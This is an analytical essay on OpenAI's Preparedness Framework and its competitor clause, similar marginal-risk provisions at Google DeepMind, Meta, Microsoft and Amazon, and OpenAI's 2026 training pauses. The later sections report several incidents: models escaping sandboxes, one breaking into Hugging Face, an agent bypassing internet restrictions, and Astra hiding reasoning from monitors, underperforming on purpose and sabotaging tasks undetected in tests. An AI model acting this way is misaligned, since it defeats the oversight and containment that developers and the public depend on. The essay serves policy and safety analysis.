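### How an adjustment would end

The clause sets no end date or review date, and it does not oblige OpenAI to restore the old safeguards. If OpenAI has to meet the fourth condition continuously, it would have to improve its safeguards whenever the rival's improvements caught up with them, and it might eventually return to its original level. But if the rival withdrew its model, OpenAI would have no rival safeguards to exceed, and the clause would not require it to reverse the adjustment even though the original reason for it was gone.

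OpenAI promises to review the whole framework at least once a year, and to review safeguards when it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Neither promise specifically covers safeguards that OpenAI has deliberately lowered.

### Who decides

The main advisory body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the group a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has reached a threshold or ask for more thorough research, such as laboratory studies or testing by outsiders. It also receives a Safeguards Report, which describes how the model could cause severe harm, what OpenAI will do to prevent this, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The group then asks for more evidence or recommends release, stronger safeguards or a more limited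 release.

The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. It may also decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". There is a reasonable case for this rule, since advisers could otherwise gain an unintended veto over a release by never finishing their review. But a deadline would also have prevented this, and the rule as written lets Leadership bypass the group even when the group is working quickly.

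Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. An adviser who often recommends delay can therefore serve another term only if the person receiving that advice reappoints them.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But Leadership does not need the board's approval before a release, and the framework does not require Leadership to give the committee special notice when rejecting the group's advice. If the board reversed a decision after a release, OpenAI could cut off access to a model that runs only on its servers, but it could not undo harm that had already happened or recall published model weights.

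Employees may find out about an override before the public does. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations. OpenAI promises to share its reasoning for a major release with the public, but not the group's recommendation, so an outsider might never learn that OpenAI overruled the group.

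These arrangements let OpenAI avoid the competitor clause. If the advisory group finds the safeguards inadequate, the chief executive can disagree and accept the remaining risk without citing a rival. The group can also consider rivals in its ordinary assessment, since Section 4.2 requires it to take account of the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and public evidence about their safeguards. The framework does not specify how much this should count. If the group concluded that OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient partly because a rival's were poor, OpenAI would not have to confirm anything rigorously or announce an adjustment.

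OpenAI can also amend the framework. The advisory group reviews proposed changes, but as with its other recommendations, Leadership decides and the board may reverse the decision. At Anthropic, by contrast, the board has to approve policy changes.

### What changed from the 2023 version

OpenAI published the first version as a beta on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It already gave Leadership the final decision, prevented the advisory group from stalling decisions and let the board reverse them. It had no competitor clause, but several checks around the decision were stronger.

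| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Rival with weaker safeguards | No provision | Competitor clause |
| Appointing the Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Information for the board | Monthly reports, and documents it need not ask for | Visibility into the process, and reports it requests |
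| Urgent risks | Preparedness team can request a fast track | OpenAI can request a fast track |
| Emergency practice | Safety drills, recommended at least yearly | OpenAI gives drills lower priority |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and it is available |

The fast track is for severe risks that develop suddenly, for instance when OpenAI discovers that a model is less safe than it thought. The advisory group then handles the report urgently, while its chair works with Leadership on an immediate response. This emergency procedure does not authorise OpenAI to suspend any safeguards.

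In 2023, the Preparedness team, which ran the tests and watched for new dangers, had the right to request a fast track. Version 2 gives that right to an unspecified "we". *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders responsible for each area all reported to its head of safety, but it did not dispute the division of responsibilities. If several people each watch one kind of risk, it matters more that the framework names someone who can call for an urgent review.

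OpenAI also had a good reason for the drills. It wanted staff to practise responding to emergencies, including under pressure from the company's business and culture. Version 2 prioritises continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red-teaming is probably better than drills for finding technical flaws, but it gives executives no practice in delaying a valuable product.

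### The reaction in April 2025

Several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the new framework, clarifying its risk categories and paying more attention to dangers such as models that evade safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted people with mixed views. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update and noted that it wasn't strictly required. But he also accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw value in companies explaining openly how they manage risk, but worried that they were giving some risks lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them.

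Bogen also objected to how companies use the word "frontier". OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. No competitor clause would govern this narrow reading of the term.

Critics feared the competitor clause would encourage a race. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

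Goldman and Kahn quoted no reply from OpenAI. The clause itself comes closest to one, since in it OpenAI says it will stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

That condition limits a race to weaken safeguards but does not prevent one. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI and a second careful company both score 80. A careless rival releases a model that scores 20, and OpenAI responds by dropping to 40. If the second company has a similar clause, it can point to two competitors with weaker safeguards and may drop to 40 or below. Both stay above 20, but much of the protection is gone. The condition on overall risk should stop this if the companies apply it honestly, but each company assesses its own contribution, and each contribution may look small.

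The change in the release rule was smaller than some reporting suggested. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release anything above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing High and even Critical models. But the 2023 limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas the 2025 levels describe what a model can do before safeguards. The old version already allowed OpenAI to release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought the risk down to medium.

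OpenAI used to check its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. In version 2, it calls that approach "flawed" and assesses each safeguard in more detail. The new method may well be more accurate, but it is less mechanical, so it leaves more to the judgment of the advisers and of the executive who can overrule them.

### Whether OpenAI has used the clause

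OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under section 4.3. The release of Astra in September 2026 was an obvious occasion to consider one, because Astra was the company's first model to reach a Critical threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

In *Path to Astra*, published two days before Astra's release, OpenAI justified the decision under its ordinary rule. It said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and that these now sufficiently minimised the risk. It did not argue that a rival's conduct justified weaker protection. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes additional protections, including monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Rivals may still have influenced the decision, since section 4.2 allows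 the advisory group to consider them without any announcement.

Version 2 also still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and in the new document it says it will continue to use and develop the older one.

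OpenAI may replace the framework. In August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting it after one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company "will evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and release. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It described its safeguards again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but does not appear to have published a version 3 of the framework by early December.

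In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra apparently reached that level before the update, so OpenAI released its first Critical model under the existing rules.

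## Competitor clauses at other companies and the marginal risk argument

Anthropic and OpenAI have described what they might do if a rival released a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Other companies tend to account for rivals less visibly, through their definition of a dangerous model or a list of factors for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. All these provisions rest on much the same reasoning, that one more model adds little to a danger that already exists.

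### Six companies in October 2025

The most comprehensive study of these provisions is a GovAI policy brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025). It counted thirteen organisations with a published framework, the twelve on METR's list plus Shanghai AI Lab, and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

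The evidence is much stronger for some of the six companies than for others. Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for the approach. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September but kept a narrower provision about security. Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model", so an equally capable rival model could have kept Meta's below the threshold. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with existing tools, and Williams and colleagues inferred that these might include other companies' models.

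Williams and colleagues accept marginal risk in general, which is easier to measure than absolute risk because catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them. But they object to using a competitor as the baseline. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, whereas a competitor clause lets a company compare itself with a less safe competitor. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

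They recommend only further scrutiny and public discussion before anyone accepts the practice as a good one, and they leave specific remedies to later briefs. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern, that companies could collectively weaken their standards by measuring themselves against one another.

### The wording now in force

Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, as the latest version of its framework. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches a critical threshold for misuse if it adds severe expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore cannot bring a Google model back below the threshold. When Google later decides whether its safeguards have made the risk of a release acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well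 their developers have protected them. According to the framework, "if other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google's release probably adds little risk.

Google can also lower its protection against theft. It recommends a security level for each critical threshold, but may accept less if its measures are at least as strong as those protecting comparable models. OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to remain stronger than the other developer's, while Google's only have to match. Google's framework does not specify which developer to use for comparison if several have different levels of security. Google can also go below the recommended level without comparing itself to a rival, if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

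At Google, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of GovAI's staff, criticizes Google for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google aims to inform governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it might not put a model in that category if it had accepted the risk because a rival's model was worse.

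Meta has largely abandoned the comparison. The main test in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) is whether a model would "substantially contribute to" a catastrophe, meaning that it would be a material factor. The previous test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. Two companies' models can both be material factors, so a rival's release no longer justifies Meta's. One of the two routes to the Critical threshold still uses the old phrase, but a model that fell short of Critical because it did not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe could still count as High and need safeguards before release.

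Meta used to define a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced models in existence, so a model that only equalled its rivals was not covered. Meta has since amended the definition to add a threshold for computing power and to cover any model that is probably as advanced as one Meta has already found dangerous. However, the same amendment relaxed Meta's instruction at the Critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

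Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff rating a model's risk consider how much it adds to current tools and information, including open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards, but Microsoft can release a medium-rated model under its ordinary programme. The comparison could therefore lower a model's rating enough that Microsoft never adds the further safeguards, and outsiders would not see any safeguard being reduced.

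Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from February 2025, includes the comparison in its thresholds for weapons and hacking, which count only the help a model gives "beyond other publicly available research or tools". The framework gives internet search as an example, but a rival's chatbot is also a publicly available tool. If Amazon counts rival chatbots, every release by a rival makes these thresholds harder to reach. Evaluators are required to send senior leaders a special report only when a model crosses a threshold, so the leaders might never discuss a model that stayed below one because of a rival. Amazon's third threshold, for fully automating AI research, does not involve this comparison.

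xAI is not known to have a competitor clause. Williams and colleagues left it off their list, when its current policy was xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) of that August. This is fairly weak evidence, since they found "at least" six companies and xAI has issued new versions since, the latest being xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June.

| Company | Who decides | On what condition | Who must hear of it | What restores the stricter rule |
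|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Comparable public models have weaker safeguards, or similar models have no better security | Nobody in particular | Nothing automatic; yearly review of the framework |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | No general competitor clause | The public gets a report on each release | No competitor exception to reverse |
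| Microsoft | Executive Officers or their delegates | The model adds little to existing tools, including open-weights models | The public gets the risk rating, but not necessarily the comparison | Nothing automatic; new tests at least every six months |
| Amazon | Evaluators, then senior leaders if a model crosses a threshold | The model gives no material help beyond public research or tools | The public gets safety test information at launch | Nothing automatic; new tests before major updates |

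Of the companies in the table, only OpenAI promises to announce when a rival's model has led it to lower its safety requirements. A rival's model could therefore influence the other companies' decisions without the public knowing.

### The argument in three firms

The marginal risk argument starts from the premise that a model with some dangerous ability is already available and that attackers can get around its safeguards. A second model with the same ability and equally weak safeguards would give attackers almost nothing new, so strict safeguards on it would prevent almost no harm. The company would still have to pay for testing and monitoring, release its products later, and turn away biologists and security engineers whose honest questions look suspicious. On this argument, it would do better to relax the safeguards and spend the money on something that reduces risk.

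Williams and colleagues consider this intuitively reasonable. Whether it is correct depends on what attackers do, as a simple example shows.

In a hypothetical case, three firms have equally capable models and equal shares of the world's attackers. All three have strict safeguards, and each firm's attackers cause 1 unit of expected harm, for a total of 3. Then one firm drops its safeguards and its attackers cause 10 units, which raises the total to 12. The other two respond by relaxing their own safeguards until their attackers cause 9 units each. Both are still "more protective" than the first firm, which is the standard in OpenAI's clause, but the total is now 28. Their response added 16 units of expected harm, compared with 9 from the first firm's decision.

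This assumes that attackers keep using the same firm's model. If they all move to the weakest one, total harm rises to 30 units as soon as the first firm drops its safeguards, because all three groups cause 10 units each. The other two firms can then relax their safeguards to the 9-unit level without adding harm, because no attackers use their models. In that case, the marginal risk argument is correct.

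Most real cases would fall in between. If *s* is the share of the careful firms' attackers who would switch to the weakest model, the two firms' response adds 16 × (1 − *s*) units. If half would switch, the response adds 8 units to a total of 21, an increase of more than a third. If nine in ten would switch, it adds 1.6 units to 28.2, or about 6 percent. A company that relies on the argument therefore needs a good reason to think *s* is close to 1, but none of the companies promises to estimate *s*.

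### Whether attackers switch

According to Williams and colleagues, relaxing a second model's safeguards leaves the total harm from misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They doubt that these conditions usually hold. A terrorist might use a famous chatbot without knowing that a lesser-known one would be more helpful. Someone used to a website might struggle to run an open-weights model. Two models can also have different strengths, so an attacker might get further with both than with either alone. If so, relaxing the second model's safeguards adds harm even when every attacker can switch to the riskier one.

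A defender of the marginal risk argument can reply that anyone determined enough to attempt mass murder will presumably spend a few hours looking for the least guarded model. News of a weakly protected model also spreads quickly, and other companies often host open-weights models on ordinary websites. This is a good reply for organised groups, but it is less convincing for the unskilled individuals that many biological thresholds focus on. Safeguards are most useful against people who give up easily, and those people are also the least likely to switch to another model.

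The case for switching is strongest when the rival has published the weights of a well-known model. Nobody can withdraw copies already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. For these reasons, Microsoft's specific mention of open-weights models is easier to defend than a comparison with any available tool.

### Misjudging a rival

A company that wants to lower its safeguards without adding much risk has to establish that a rival's model has reached the dangerous level, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues expect companies to make mistakes on each point. Companies struggle to assess even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A rival's published scores may come from tests that are not comparable, or may exaggerate what the model can do.

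Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside. A rival might ban ordinary users after their third dangerous question, or reserve its model's most dangerous abilities for customers whose identity it has checked. A tester who gets the model to answer ten such questions might miss these safeguards and conclude that the model has no protection. Competition also gives companies a motive to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others.

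The best reply is that companies can reduce these errors by cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models, and a rival could give outside testers details of its monitoring in confidence. A company could also set a high standard of proof and keep its safeguards whenever the evidence was unclear. OpenAI's promise to "rigorously confirm" the scenario suggests such a standard. But a careless rival has little reason to cooperate, and a company would need information about that rival's safeguards before using a competitor clause.

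### Risks that add up

The marginal risk argument works best for misuse because an attacker who already has one dangerous model may have little use for another. A second model adds much more to other risks. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the probability that at least one escapes to 1.99 percent. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make one another more dangerous, for example by exchanging code and strategies.

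They make the same point about accidents such as bad health advice, which become more common as more people use poorly protected models. This is true but has limited relevance to the frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophes.

For theft, the marginal risk argument is stronger when the weights of an equally capable model are already public, because a thief then gains little by stealing another. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit comparisons with open models when companies decide on security, although Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the code allows them for other safeguards. The argument is weaker when a competitor's model is only poorly guarded, because it may not have been stolen yet. If a careless company has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, a careful company has a 1 percent chance, and the two risks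 are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 10.9 percent. If the careful company relaxes its security until its own chance is 9 percent, the chance of at least one theft rises to 18.1 percent.

A defender can accept all this and apply the argument only to misuse. Google DeepMind comes close to doing so. It lists other companies' models among the factors for judging safeguards against misuse, but not in the corresponding list for misalignment and automated AI research. However, its security rule lets it compare its protection against theft with that of "other models", which need not be public, even for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's clause also covers AI self-improvement, where much of the danger is cumulative.

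### A baseline that keeps rising

Even accurate judgments can add up to a bad result. Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which each company adds an amount of risk that looks small by itself and nobody notices the total. In the three-firm example without switching, a jump from 1 unit to 9 would be hard to call small, but the two careful firms could get there gradually. If they take turns raising the total by 5 percent, which each regards as negligible, it goes from 12 to 12.6, then to about 13.2, and passes 28 on the eighteenth step, after each firm has taken nine steps that all passed the test.

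The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also warned of "risk creep", according to Williams and colleagues. The Forum's own report treats higher marginal risk as one reason to include a danger in a framework, and describes a model with such risk as offering more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. If existing tools include last year's models, frameworks could stop covering a danger as it becomes common.

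The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline. If both firms had measured every increase against the original 12 units, they would have reached their combined 5 percent limit after one step. Google's misuse thresholds and OpenAI's biology threshold already have fixed baselines, but both companies let current rivals influence the choice of safeguards, and there the baseline can still rise. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover absolute risk, which makes a slow increase easier to notice, but they do not set a limit.

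If unguarded models have become universal, a company that measures risk against a fixed baseline will keep maintaining safeguards that no longer protect anyone.

### Holding the line and falling behind

A competitor clause also changes what companies can expect from one another, because it lets the least responsible firm set the standard. A rival that had been considering better safeguards may then see less point in them. In the version of the example where all attackers switch, the two careful firms add no harm when they relax to 9. But if the careless firm then returns to 1, the attackers move to one of the other two, and total harm falls only from 30 to 27. It would have fallen to 3 if the careful firms had kept their safeguards. A safeguard that prevents no harm today can therefore prevent harm later, if anyone can persuade or compel the careless firm to improve.

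Once the others have relaxed their safeguards, the careless firm could use the argument too, truthfully claiming that better safeguards of its own would make little difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops mesothelioma after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could claim that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. They think AI companies could face similar liability, particularly a company that recognised a danger, protected against it, and then weakened the protection because a competitor had none.

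The best defence of relaxing safety commitments is that a careful company may otherwise lose customers to a careless competitor, and those customers would then use a less safe model. The careful company would also lose revenue, influence over regulation, and the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic relied on this kind of reasoning to justify its 2026 rewrite.

The first part of this defence can be put into numbers for a risk that grows with ordinary use, with units measuring the harm from each firm's customers. If a careful firm at 1 loses a share *f* of its customers to the careless firm at 10, total harm rises by 9*f*. If it relaxes to 9 and keeps them all, total harm rises by 8. On this count, relaxing is better only if the firm would otherwise have lost more than eight-ninths of its customers. A smaller relaxation, from 1 to 3, adds 2 units and is worthwhile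 if it prevents the loss of more than two-ninths. The fear of losing customers can thus justify a modest relaxation much more easily than one that nearly matches the worst firm.

Lost influence and research are harder to measure and could outweigh everything else in this calculation. But Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers and staff, prepare a company for future regulation, and protect it after an accident. They offer no figures for these benefits, and the companies offer none for what they would lose by falling behind.

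The argument that safeguards make a company fall behind is also separate from the argument that attackers can go elsewhere. Safeguards could put a company at a disadvantage even if relaxing them would cause considerable harm. The condition on overall risk in OpenAI's clause rules out relaxing them in that case. A company that wanted to accept more risk now to stay influential would have to defend that choice openly or find another way around its commitment.

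## OpenAI's training pauses from August to October 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has clauses that let the company do less, but it also requires the company to stop in some cases. That requirement became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI halted some of its work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model four weeks later.

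### The halt rule

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even for a model it does not plan to release.

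The halt ends when OpenAI has specified the standard, which is easier than putting it into practice. If staff finished writing the standard an hour after a model crossed the threshold, the halt could end then. Only the separate duty to have safeguards during development would then stop OpenAI from training the model in an insecure environment. The rule does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or to have an outsider approve it.

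It is also unclear when the halt begins. Testing takes time, so OpenAI may suspect for weeks that a model is Critical before it can be sure.

### From the July breach to the restart

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided task by task what could resume.

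OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, dates the start of this pause to late July. If so, the halt rule did not cause the pause, because OpenAI did not reach its first conclusion about Astra's cyber capability until the evening of 6 August.

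OpenAI announced that conclusion the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability and describes the stricter controls it was introducing, such as isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet these requirements and allowed the others to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told the outlet OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

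The public learned of the two-week pause on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. By then, OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI had yet to move many other Astra workloads to more secure environments, and was moving safety and alignment work first. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and customer product work also continued.

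On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it designated Astra Critical. OpenAI said it had restarted the run after introducing new safety and security requirements, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

### Whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard

OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule. Its 7 August announcement refers to "strengthened security control requirements", so the company may already have specified a Critical standard internally. In that case the halt ended almost immediately, and OpenAI was free to continue any work on Astra that met the standard. It stopped the work that didn't meet it, as its duty to have safeguards during development would require.

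The announcement of 18 August makes this reading less certain. OpenAI wrote that over the preceding weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements, which suggests that it was still working them out after 7 August. It published only examples:

- Code that a model has written must run in stronger sandboxes, which are environments cut off from other systems.
- Breaking into one workload or supporting service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
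- OpenAI must keep testing its defences with simulated attacks.

These are sensible principles, but they do not specify how well the defences must work. A fuller standard might require that a sandbox withstand a week of attacks by OpenAI's strongest model. The announcement of 1 September comes closer to a specification, but OpenAI published it four days after restarting its largest run. It says that safeguards for a Critical model must cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, during development as well as after release.

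None of these announcements contains a complete Critical standard, and OpenAI continued some work on Astra throughout. The company may still have complied, since the rule requires only that it specify a standard. Outsiders cannot check whether or when it did so.

OpenAI could also argue that suspicion alone did not trigger the rule, so it did not have to halt training until 1 September. Under that argument, it would have needed a finished standard by that date, because it had already restarted the large run.

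Press accounts differed on what the framework required. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI had to "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, while Forlini wrote that the company had committed to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Forlini's description is closer to the framework's text, but OpenAI's conduct looks more like the slowdown Axios described.

There is a reasonable case for a partial halt. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out what it could do, and evaluating a model arguably doesn't count as developing it. The smaller training runs are harder to reconcile with a rule against further development, although OpenAI used them partly to test its safeguards.

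Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was more sceptical, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some releases but that "neither is stopping". Anthropic, which in February had dropped its general commitment to pause, argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Forlini thought it was hard to judge whether OpenAI's new rules were adequate, because the company had not yet published a full technical account of the July incident.

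OpenAI said that meeting the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It told reporters that the requirements were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent.

### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI had already judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release when it announced the Critical designation on 1 September. Some of the evidence came from a test based on the July incident. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking exercises and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those instead of solving the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, tried to reach the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never tried. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra also received about half as many flags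 for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

OpenAI also limited who could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get access first, and more defenders would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with some legitimate work.

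The evidence was less reassuring for another safeguard, the automated monitoring of Astra's tool use. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being detected.

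OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. But fewer flags could result from either better behaviour or more concealment. The test with tempting targets is stronger evidence of better behaviour because it measured what Astra tried to do, though a model might also behave well because it recognised the test.

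OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, and it later used external testers to look for ways around the safeguards. In its announcements, OpenAI did not name any outside body that confirmed the safeguards were sufficient or that the conditions for restarting training had been met. It attributed the pauses, restarts and release to the company, without naming the person who made the release decision.

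### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, another OpenAI agent got around the company's internet restrictions during training. Its search task should have used only a stored copy of the web, but the agent found a gap that let it send questions to a public chatbot. This was far less harmful than the July incident, but it exposed a fault in the improved defences. Kahn concluded that the August measures had been insufficient.

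The monitoring worked better than the restrictions. OpenAI's system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's later account. Yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown system had failed.

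OpenAI's August procedure should have ended the run sooner. For the most urgent alerts, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Unauthorised internet access presumably fell into this category, in which case the run should have ended within about 50 minutes of the breach.

OpenAI had prepared a safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptable) for the run. The safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to an OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). That assumption proved false, so OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

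OpenAI dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places the decision to halt development on Friday 25 September, so the wider part of the pause may have been shorter.

This time, OpenAI announced in advance that it would end the pause only after verifying that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for other weaknesses. It also told the Associated Press that it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

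By the time training resumed, OpenAI had added two independent layers of blocking. It published a fuller account on 23 October, when KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the restart. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Those results suggest that the tests were demanding, but OpenAI both ran them and decided when they were enough.

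| | What stopped | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause, probably from late July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and product work | Better isolation, network controls and monitoring |
| Restrictions on Astra from 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | Astra work that met them | Each workload could resume once it met the controls |
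| Hold on the largest run, until 28 August | A large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements |
| Pause of 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models and use without tools, which the announced pause did not cover | A fix for the network gap and further attacks on the defences |

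OpenAI judged for itself in every case whether it could resume. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own report on the July incident, but investigating a past failure does not confirm that a new system is ready. An outside reviewer might also have missed the gap that the agent found in September, but would have had less reason than OpenAI to want the large run to restart.

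### What OpenAI made permanent

Before July, OpenAI did not monitor all its training and research. Constantin reported that it had left the model that broke into Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do. In August, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems.

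OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it. If a training run used 100 units of compute, 60 of them for inference, monitoring all of that inference would add about 12 units. Constantin's description of the overhead as "a fifth of the machine" is therefore too high for a run like this, although OpenAI says the overhead varies a great deal.

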